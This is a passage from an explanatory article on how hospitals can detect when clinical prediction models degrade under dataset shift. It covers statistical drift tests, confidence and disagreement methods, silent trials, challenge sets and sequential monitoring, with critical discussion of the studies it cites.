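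Several of the detected shifts reduced model performance. The AUROC of a model from community hospitals fell by 0.05 for patients over 65 at academic hospitals. The two blood tests were BNP, which doctors use to look for heart failure, and D-dimer, which they use to look for clots. After staff changed how often they ordered these tests, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The paper gives conflicting dates for the two changes, so readers cannot judge how quickly the detector responded.

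The detector raised no alarm about the new troponin test, and it is hard to judge whether it should have. No alarm was needed if the model remained accurate with the new test, but the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the model did. The main results also don't include a false alarm rate for ordinary months, so a hospital can't tell from them how much work the detector would create.

#### What retraining recovered

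Subasri and colleagues then simulated a hospital that retrained its model whenever the detector raised an alarm. The best version tested 1,000 encounters at a time, raised an alarm at a p-value below 0.01, and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. It did better than retraining on a fixed schedule or not retraining at all.

The size of the gain is doubtful, though its direction is more believable. The paper reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would need to have fallen to 0.56 or lower, close to guessing. It had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of patients the paper describes, and a drop that large would be extraordinary. The researchers also appear to have picked the best settings using the same period in which they measured the gain, so those settings might do less well in future.

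Training on data from all seven hospitals produced a more plausible gain of about 0.04 in AUROC for both community and academic hospitals. But a model got steadily worse at academic hospitals as the team added more community data.

The detector worked without outcome data, but retraining required records of which recent patients had died. The researchers allowed 60 days partly because those records arrive late. A lender whose loans run for five years could receive the same alarm and have almost no recent loan outcomes to retrain on.

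### Measuring how unusual one patient is

Tests on batches don't help a doctor who has one patient to assess. A similarity score measures how far a single record lies from the development data. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on the development data learns which combinations of values are common there. If it rebuilds a new patient's record badly, that patient is probably unusual. Developers can give other hospitals the trained autoencoder without sharing patients' records.

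One study used data on 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced at five Dutch hospitals. It trained a model on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. The differences between hospitals occurred naturally. In all five tests, the model made larger errors for the patients that an autoencoder scored as most unusual. At one hospital, errors rose gradually as patients became more unusual, then jumped for the most unusual tenth.

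Part of this increase may arise because the unusual patients are sicker. The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), which tends to rise when deaths are more common. If 3% of patients die and a model gives everyone a 3% risk, its score is 0.029. If 10% die and it gives everyone a 10% risk, its score is 0.09, although it is equally well calibrated. A higher score for unusual patients therefore does not prove that the model estimates their risk less accurately.

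At another hospital, the model still did worse after the researchers weighted the hospital's patients to resemble those in the development data. A similarity warning would not have helped much there, because the model also did worse on patients similar to those in the development data.

#### A proposal to warn doctors

*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 policy proposal from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, recommends a voluntary tool called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a doctor used an AI device on a scan, the tool would compare that scan with the images used to develop and test the device. If the scan was an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, get a second check or treat the device's answer with less confidence.

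Paragon argues that certifying devices or having hospitals assess the training data would be too expensive for rural hospitals and would reveal little about any one patient. Paragon is right that broad categories can mislead. A dataset can include enough older women but no scan that resembles a particular older woman's. The tool could also detect differences caused by a scanner or a technician.

But the proposal depends on devices getting the unusual scans wrong, and whether they do varies from case to case. If most warnings are false alarms, doctors may ignore them, as clinicians at Penda did with frequent alerts. Paragon also presents the tool as an alternative to making companies disclose their training data. For a buyer worried about labels, the tool would be less useful than disclosure, because a scan can resemble thousands of training images that all have the wrong label.

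### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly. One estimate is the model's average confidence in its answers, which equals its accuracy if its probabilities are well calibrated. But models often remain confident after the data shifts, so this estimate can be far too high.

*Average thresholded confidence*, the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), adjusts for this using old cases with known outcomes. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 old cases. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of them exceed. If only 820 of 1,000 new cases exceed the same level, the estimated accuracy is 82%. Some answers above the level may be wrong and some below it right, but in the old cases there are equally many of each. The method assumes that this will also be true of the new data.

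*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested estimates of sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) on artificially altered pictures of everyday objects. Estimates taken directly from the model's confidence were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average. A single threshold reduced the error to about 17 points, and separate thresholds for each class reduced it to 8.5. A hospital that needs 90% sensitivity still could not rely on an estimate with an error of 8.5 points.

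#### Two new scanners

Guan and Zhou compared model confidence with tests of the inputs on data with a natural shift. They ran a tumour-detection model on tissue images from five hospitals, none of which had supplied training data. Three hospitals had the same make of scanner and served as the reference, and the other two each had a different make.

| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
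|---|---|---|
| Distance of inputs from the reference, compared with normal variation | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | Fell by about 0.25 | Rose by 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | Fell by 0.05 to 0.06 | Rose by 0.09 to 0.12 |

All four input tests flagged both hospitals. By the measure in the table, the hospital where the model worked well looked twice as unusual as the one where it failed. An input test would therefore have given a correct alarm at one hospital and a stronger false alarm at the other.

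The confidence index measures how far the model's tumour probabilities are from 50%, on a scale from 0 (always undecided) to 1 (always certain). It pointed in the right direction at both hospitals. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital share a scanner and a laboratory, so the result is closer to two observations than to 40. They also kept the share of tumour images at half. In ordinary use, a change in this share could move the index even if the model's accuracy stayed the same.

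Confidence can also be misleading. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as the letter on the edge of an X-ray, can become more confident as it becomes less accurate, so a confidence index would show an improvement.

*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) measured both false alarms and missed failures in an experiment on radio networks. It set its detectors to give false alarms on 5% of familiar data. An input test then flagged 43% of the stretches of data from one harmless shift, but only 13% of those from a shift that severely degraded the model. Medical data may behave differently, but the experiment shows that an input test can raise more alarms when a shift is harmless than when it damages the model.

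### Looking for disagreement between models

Another approach tests whether the training data determine a model's answers for new patients, regardless of how unusual those patients' data are. Many different models can fit the same training data. If they all give the same answer for new patients, the training data probably determine that answer. If their answers can vary widely, the original model's answer was partly arbitrary.

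*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turns this idea into a test called the Detectron. It trains new models to match the known answers on the training data and to contradict the original model on the new cases. Training rewards matching one more training case more than contradicting the original on every new case, so the new models can contradict it only where the training data allow. A second set of models is trained to contradict the original on ordinary cases. If contradicting the original is much easier on the new cases than on the ordinary ones, the Detectron raises an alarm.

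Ginsberg and colleagues report that their method detected shifts better than existing methods with as few as ten new cases, whereas the output test by Rabanser and colleagues usually needed hundreds. However, the Ginsberg method requires access to the training data and new training for every test, which a hospital using a vendor's model may not be able to arrange.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements with a method called D3M. The developer trains a model whose last layer can produce many slightly different sets of answers, and records how much these differ from the model's usual answers on ordinary data. In use, D3M raises an alarm if the disagreement exceeds, for example, 95% of the recorded values, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% when nothing has changed. The researchers tested D3M on differences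 between hospitals and on hospital records over time, and report few false alarms about harmless shifts.

Both methods rely on models disagreeing where they are wrong, so they can't detect a mistake that all the models share. Such mistakes can occur because every model learned from the same data. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantee that D3M flags harmful shifts but not harmless ones also depends on assumptions about the shift and the true outcomes, which a hospital could not check without knowing those outcomes.

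### Requiring evidence that a model is suitable

Most tests assume that nothing has changed, so a clinic with few patients will usually get no alarm and may conclude that nothing has changed. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) reverses the burden of proof. Its filter returns "suitable" only if there is enough evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than an agreed margin, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

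The model's provider first trains a small second model on old cases with known outcomes. The second model estimates the chance that each prediction is right from 12 signals, mostly measures of confidence. The filter averages these chances over the provider's test cases and over the user's new cases, and tests whether the difference between the two averages is within the margin.

The team tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and cell images, with natural shifts such as later years and other regions. For satellite images from new conditions, the filter was right 91.9% of the time, with a margin of zero. It wrongly approved the model in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. For cell images from new conditions, these figures were 97.5% and 3.1%. In the satellite experiments, the filter never approved a model that had lost more than three percentage points of accuracy.

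That record comes from nearly 29,000 experiments, but they reused 46 groups of images and three trained versions of one model, so it is weaker evidence than that many independent experiments would provide. The filter was also cautious, often returning "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen by less than three points.

The filter's guarantee depends on the second model being well calibrated for the user's data, which the user cannot check with unlabelled cases. Pouget and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample from the user. Suppose the agreed margin is three points and the sample shows that the filter overestimates accuracy by four points at the new site. The filter should approve the model only if its estimated accuracy there is at least one point higher than on the provider's test data. Without such a sample, the user has to trust that the estimate is as good at the new site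 as on the provider's test data.

Approval also covers only average accuracy, so a model can pass even if it does badly for a small group or its probabilities become misleading. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients well, but their calibration got worse.

### Four changes a hospital might face

The table applies these results to four kinds of problem, assuming that the hospital has enough cases for the test to work. It separates changes in treatment that affect the model's inputs from those that don't.

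| Change | Input test or similarity score | Test of outputs | Confidence or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different case mix | Usually a signal | A signal if predictions change | A signal if the model is less sure about the new patients |
| New scanner | Usually a signal, harmful or not | A signal if predictions change | Often a signal if accuracy falls, but not after some shortcuts |
| Wrong label in the development data | None | None | None |
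| New treatment policy that changes the inputs | Usually a signal | A signal if predictions change | Uncertain |
| New treatment policy that leaves the inputs unchanged | None | None | None |

These detectors are best suited to finding changes in case mix. Even then, a hospital would still benefit from checking age, sex and admission route separately, because a count of older patients is easier to interpret than a single p-value for 91 inputs. When a hospital installs a new scanner, the installation date is a better warning than any statistic, and experts can read a sample of the first scans.

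Tests of a model's inputs can detect a change in medical practice only if it changes those inputs. The Toronto detector, for example, detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. A new drug that is not among the model's inputs might not affect them, and then no test of the inputs could find the change, as the proof with two groups of loan applicants showed.

None of the methods in the table can detect a label that records the wrong thing, because they all take the development data as the standard. In the clinic that trained its fracture model on the plaster-room log, new X-rays would look like the old ones, the model's predictions would have high confidence, and other models trained on the same log would agree with them. The suitability filter could correctly report that the model was as accurate as before, even though that accuracy was for predicting who would get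 a cast and the clinic needed the model to detect fractures.

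## Local trials and monitoring in live use

To learn how often its model is right, a hospital has to follow its own patients until it knows their outcomes, because label-free detectors cannot measure this. It can do so before launch, while the model does not affect care, or afterwards, when the model may change the outcomes.

### Silent trials

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, describe a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The method works as follows:

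1. Researchers run the model on each new patient and store its predictions where clinicians can't see them.
2. Clinicians treat the patients as usual.
3. When the outcomes are known, the researchers compare them with the predictions, both overall and for separate groups.
4. If the model does worse than expected, they look for the cause and correct it.
5. They test the corrected model on new patients, because they chose the correction to suit the first ones.

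The kidney model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back during development. In the first silent trial, on 523 kidneys, its AUROC was 0.50 and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data. Giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92. Without outcomes, the team could still tell that the model was useless because it flagged every kidney, but they needed outcomes to confirm that converting the images to JPEG had fixed the problem.

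Live data can also differ from research data in less obvious ways. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent trial at the University of Michigan of a model that predicts infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that patients often catch in hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.767 over the year, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's records. The team then extracted the same patients' data again from the research database, where staff had had time to complete and correct the records, and the model scored 0.783. The small drop therefore seems to have come from the live data feed rather than a change in the patients.

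That explanation is uncertain, because only 188 of the 26,864 hospital stays involved an infection and all of these differences could be due to chance. But the feed did fail on 10 days, and about a fifth of the model's 8,070 inputs differed between the two versions more than 1% of the time. Testing only on the research database would have missed these problems.

How long a silent trial takes depends on how soon the outcomes arrive. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a London children's hospital that could check its length-of-stay predictions every month. But a silent trial can't show whether clinicians would follow the model's advice. According to a review cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, hospitals have no formal guidance on how to run silent trials, and they report them in very different ways.

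### Small sets of difficult cases

A random sample of patients includes few with rare conditions, so a silent trial may take years to test a model on those conditions. A challenge set is a small collection of local cases chosen to include more of the rare and dangerous ones. *The Challenge Dataset* describes one that Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues built from 410 chest X-rays at a hospital group near Toronto. The group was considering software that picks out abnormal X-rays for radiologists to read first.

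The set contained the 250 most recent suitable X-rays and 160 that the researchers chose, largely by searching radiologists' reports for terms such as "bullet" and "foreign body". They also included 40 cases of collapsed lung, half with a chest tube, to check whether models were detecting the tube instead of the collapse.

The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9%, but it was 75.2% on the 250 recent X-rays. It was between 50% and 52.5% on chosen X-rays with critical findings, unusual findings or only one finding. The software and three comparison models all missed an obvious case of air trapped in the middle of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

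Part of the 20.7-point gap may arise because the software looks for ten types of problem in the lungs and chest, while the hospital group counted any abnormality that a radiologist had reported. But the group wanted to use the software to sort X-rays by whether they had any abnormality, so the lower figure was the relevant one.

The chosen X-rays help find faults, but they include too many difficult cases to measure everyday accuracy. Suppose a model detects 80% of ordinary abnormalities and 50% of rare ones. If 2% of abnormal X-rays are rare cases, its everyday sensitivity is 79.4%. In a test set where half of the abnormal X-rays are rare cases, its sensitivity is 65%. A hospital could correct for this if it knew how common each kind of case was, but it is simpler to report the random sample separately, as Sanayei and colleagues did.

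The results for each difficult category are also imprecise. If a model detects 10 of 20 unusual findings, its true sensitivity for such findings could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. That range still excludes 95.9%. A radiologist can also learn from the X-rays that the model missed, even if there are only a few.

### Repeated tests after launch

A model that passes these tests can still get worse later, so hospitals need to keep checking it, but more checks mean more false alarms. If a hospital runs an independent test each month at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

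Sequential testing avoids this by setting the alarm limit for the whole monitoring period instead of for each check. One common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 70%. It keeps a running total, adding 3 for each true case the model misses and subtracting 1 for each it detects, but never going below zero. At 80% sensitivity, ten cases change the total by an average of 2 × 3 − 8 = −2, so it stays near zero. At 70%, they change it by an average of 3 × 3 − 7 = +2, so it climbs until it passes the limit. A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real drop.

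Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a more flexible version. It estimates a model's original performance from early data and adjusts the limit over time to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at the chosen level. They tested it on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. When they left the model unchanged, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, but when they kept retraining the model, it remained well calibrated.

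Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring with known error rates should be standard for medical AI. They describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. They mention sequential testing mainly as a way to reduce the number of labelled cases needed. They also recommend methods that control false alarms when many tests run at once, such as one for each group of patients.

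The argument is sound for models with clear outcomes, but a guaranteed false-alarm rate does not show how many real problems a test will miss. Dolin and colleagues also leave out language models, whose answers can be wrong in ways that no single recorded outcome would reveal.

### How many cases a test needs

The number of true cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from *p* to *q*, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, is approximately:

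n = [1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

For a fall from 80% to 70%, this gives (0.658 + 0.385)² ÷ 0.01, or about 109 cases. If 3% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 3,600 encounters. Sanayei and colleagues, who use a slightly different method, give a figure of 130 cases for the same two sensitivities. The table shows how long the wait would be at two hospitals where 3% of patients have sepsis:

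| Fall in sensitivity | True cases needed | Hospital with 2,000 encounters a year | Hospital with 50,000 encounters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | About 420 | 7 years | 3 months |
| 80% to 70% | About 110 | 22 months | 4 weeks |
| 80% to 60% | About 30 | 6 months | 1 week |

The small hospital can detect a collapse in the model's sensitivity within months, but detecting a moderate decline takes longer. By the time it had enough cases to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the model would have missed about 11 more patients than if sensitivity had stayed at 80%. The hospital would still have a one-in-five chance of not detecting the fall. Checking men and women separately would take about twice as long.

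These figures are also optimistic because they are based on a single test at the end. Sequential testing can detect a large fall early, but it generally needs more cases than a single test to detect a moderate one. The hospital also has to find the cases the model missed. If staff review only patients with an alert, they can calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) but not the sensitivity.

### How Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts

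In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version of Epic's sepsis model without waiting for a statistical test. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that the hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. This was three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* adds that the hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision, so the nurses' complaints reached people who could act on them.

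Alert counts from 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, support what the nurses said. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations had removed some of the healthier patients, but losing only patients without alerts would have raised the share to about 14%, so the rest of the increase must have come from the patients who were in the hospitals.

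Two weeks after the first case, the share had reached 15%. A daily count of alerts, which requires no outcome data, might therefore have given Michigan an earlier warning if its hospital followed the same pattern. The count would not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. The 2021 letter calls them spurious, but Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure their accuracy. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill even if they did not have bacterial sepsis.

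Staff are good at noticing when a model raises too many alerts. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the share of women whom an unchanged AI model would recall for more tests. A clinic would notice that increase quickly, but if the update had made the model miss cancers, recalls would have fallen and probably no one would have complained. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise describes user complaints as unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI.

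### When alerts change the outcomes

Even a hospital with complete outcome records can misjudge a model that works, because treatment prompted by the alerts can prevent the outcomes the model predicted. Suppose that 50 patients would go into septic shock without extra treatment. The model alerts doctors to 40 of them and to 60 patients who would not, so its sensitivity is 80% and its PPV is 40%. Doctors treat everyone with an alert and prevent half of the 40 cases. The records then show septic shock in 20 of the 100 patients with an alert and in 10 of the other patients, so the model appears to have a PPV of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%.

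A test for a drop in sensitivity might then raise an alarm because the treatment worked. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model could start rating such patients as low risk and stop flagging them.

Alerts seem to affect treatment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses passed about 55% of a live model's alerts to doctors, and that patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The nurses may have passed on the most worrying cases, so this comparison is weaker evidence than MetroHealth's randomised trial, in which alerts led to faster antibiotics.

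#### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

A hospital could withhold a small random share of alerts and see what happens to those patients under ordinary care. Some of them may be harmed because nobody received the warning. The hospital would also learn slowly. If it withheld 5% of 1,000 alerts a year and 10 of those 50 patients fell ill, the true PPV could plausibly be from 10% to 34%. Withholding alerts is easier to justify before anyone has shown that they help, which is a good reason to run a silent trial first.

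A randomised rollout builds the same comparison into the launch. Wards or clinicians start receiving alerts in random order, and those still waiting serve as the control group. This can show whether patients benefit, but it requires many wards and close coordination. *AI as an intervention* also notes that randomised trials of AI are expensive. Once everyone has the alerts, no control group remains for detecting a later decline.

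Feng and colleagues propose a way to use records of treatment without withholding anything. The hospital monitors only the patients who did not get extra treatment, and tracks whether those with the same predicted risk fall ill more or less often over time. If 30% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% used to fall ill and now 45% do, the model has probably become less accurate.

This works if the data include doctors' reasons for treating someone. It can also work if unrecorded reasons distort the results by a constant amount, because a constant error does not hide a change. Neither assumption is easy to check. Doctors who come to trust a model may also treat nearly everyone with a high score, leaving few untreated patients for the comparison. Feng and colleagues used simulations to examine how over-trust can delay detection.

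#### Lenders and insurers

An insurer that gives high-risk members extra appointments has the same problem as the hospital, because the appointments may prevent the hospital stays that the model predicted. The problem is worse for a lender, because refused applicants have no repayment outcomes.

A lender can learn how often its model wrongly refuses people by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, much as a hospital might withhold alerts at random. Suppose it lends $10,000 to each of 500 such applicants, 20% of them default, and it loses half of each defaulted loan. The test costs $500,000, before counting interest earned on the other loans.

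### Testing every model at every site

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue for recurring local validation, in which hospitals test each model on their own patients before launch and regularly afterwards. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital is run, such as which tests staff order, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at another. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

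The variation between hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model supports this argument, as do the faults in Toronto and at Michigan, which came from local files and data feeds that no test at another hospital would have included. But "replaced" is too strong. A small hospital may need years to collect enough cases for a precise result, and in the meantime tests at other hospitals can at least reveal a model that fails widely. Local tests can also repeat a local mistake, such as the clinic's plaster-room labels.

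The best interval between tests is also unclear. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland in which models that predict deaths stayed effective for more than a year after training. Michigan's sepsis alerts, however, became unmanageable within weeks. Combining a regular schedule with extra tests after known changes therefore makes sense. The 2021 letter on dataset shift suggests having hospital committees track new scanners, software updates and changes in diagnostic codes, and having clinicians report changes in their own practice.

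The strongest objection to local testing is the resources it takes. Sanayei and colleagues believe that most hospitals lack the resources to assemble a large local test set, and they designed the challenge set partly for that reason. Even the challenge set may be slow to assemble at a small site. Their rule of thumb is that a hospital can collect about one case for every 100 X-rays it takes, so a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year would need about four years to collect 400 cases. They have not checked this rule at other sites. Most US hospitals say they test at least some of their models locally, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

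Small hospitals could pool their results, although *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that data held in separate systems may make this difficult. Ten hospitals with 60 sepsis cases a year each would together reach 109 cases in just over two months. That would be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% if it affected all ten, for example after a faulty vendor update. If sensitivity fell at only one hospital, the pooled figure would drop by one percentage point, and the test would probably miss it.
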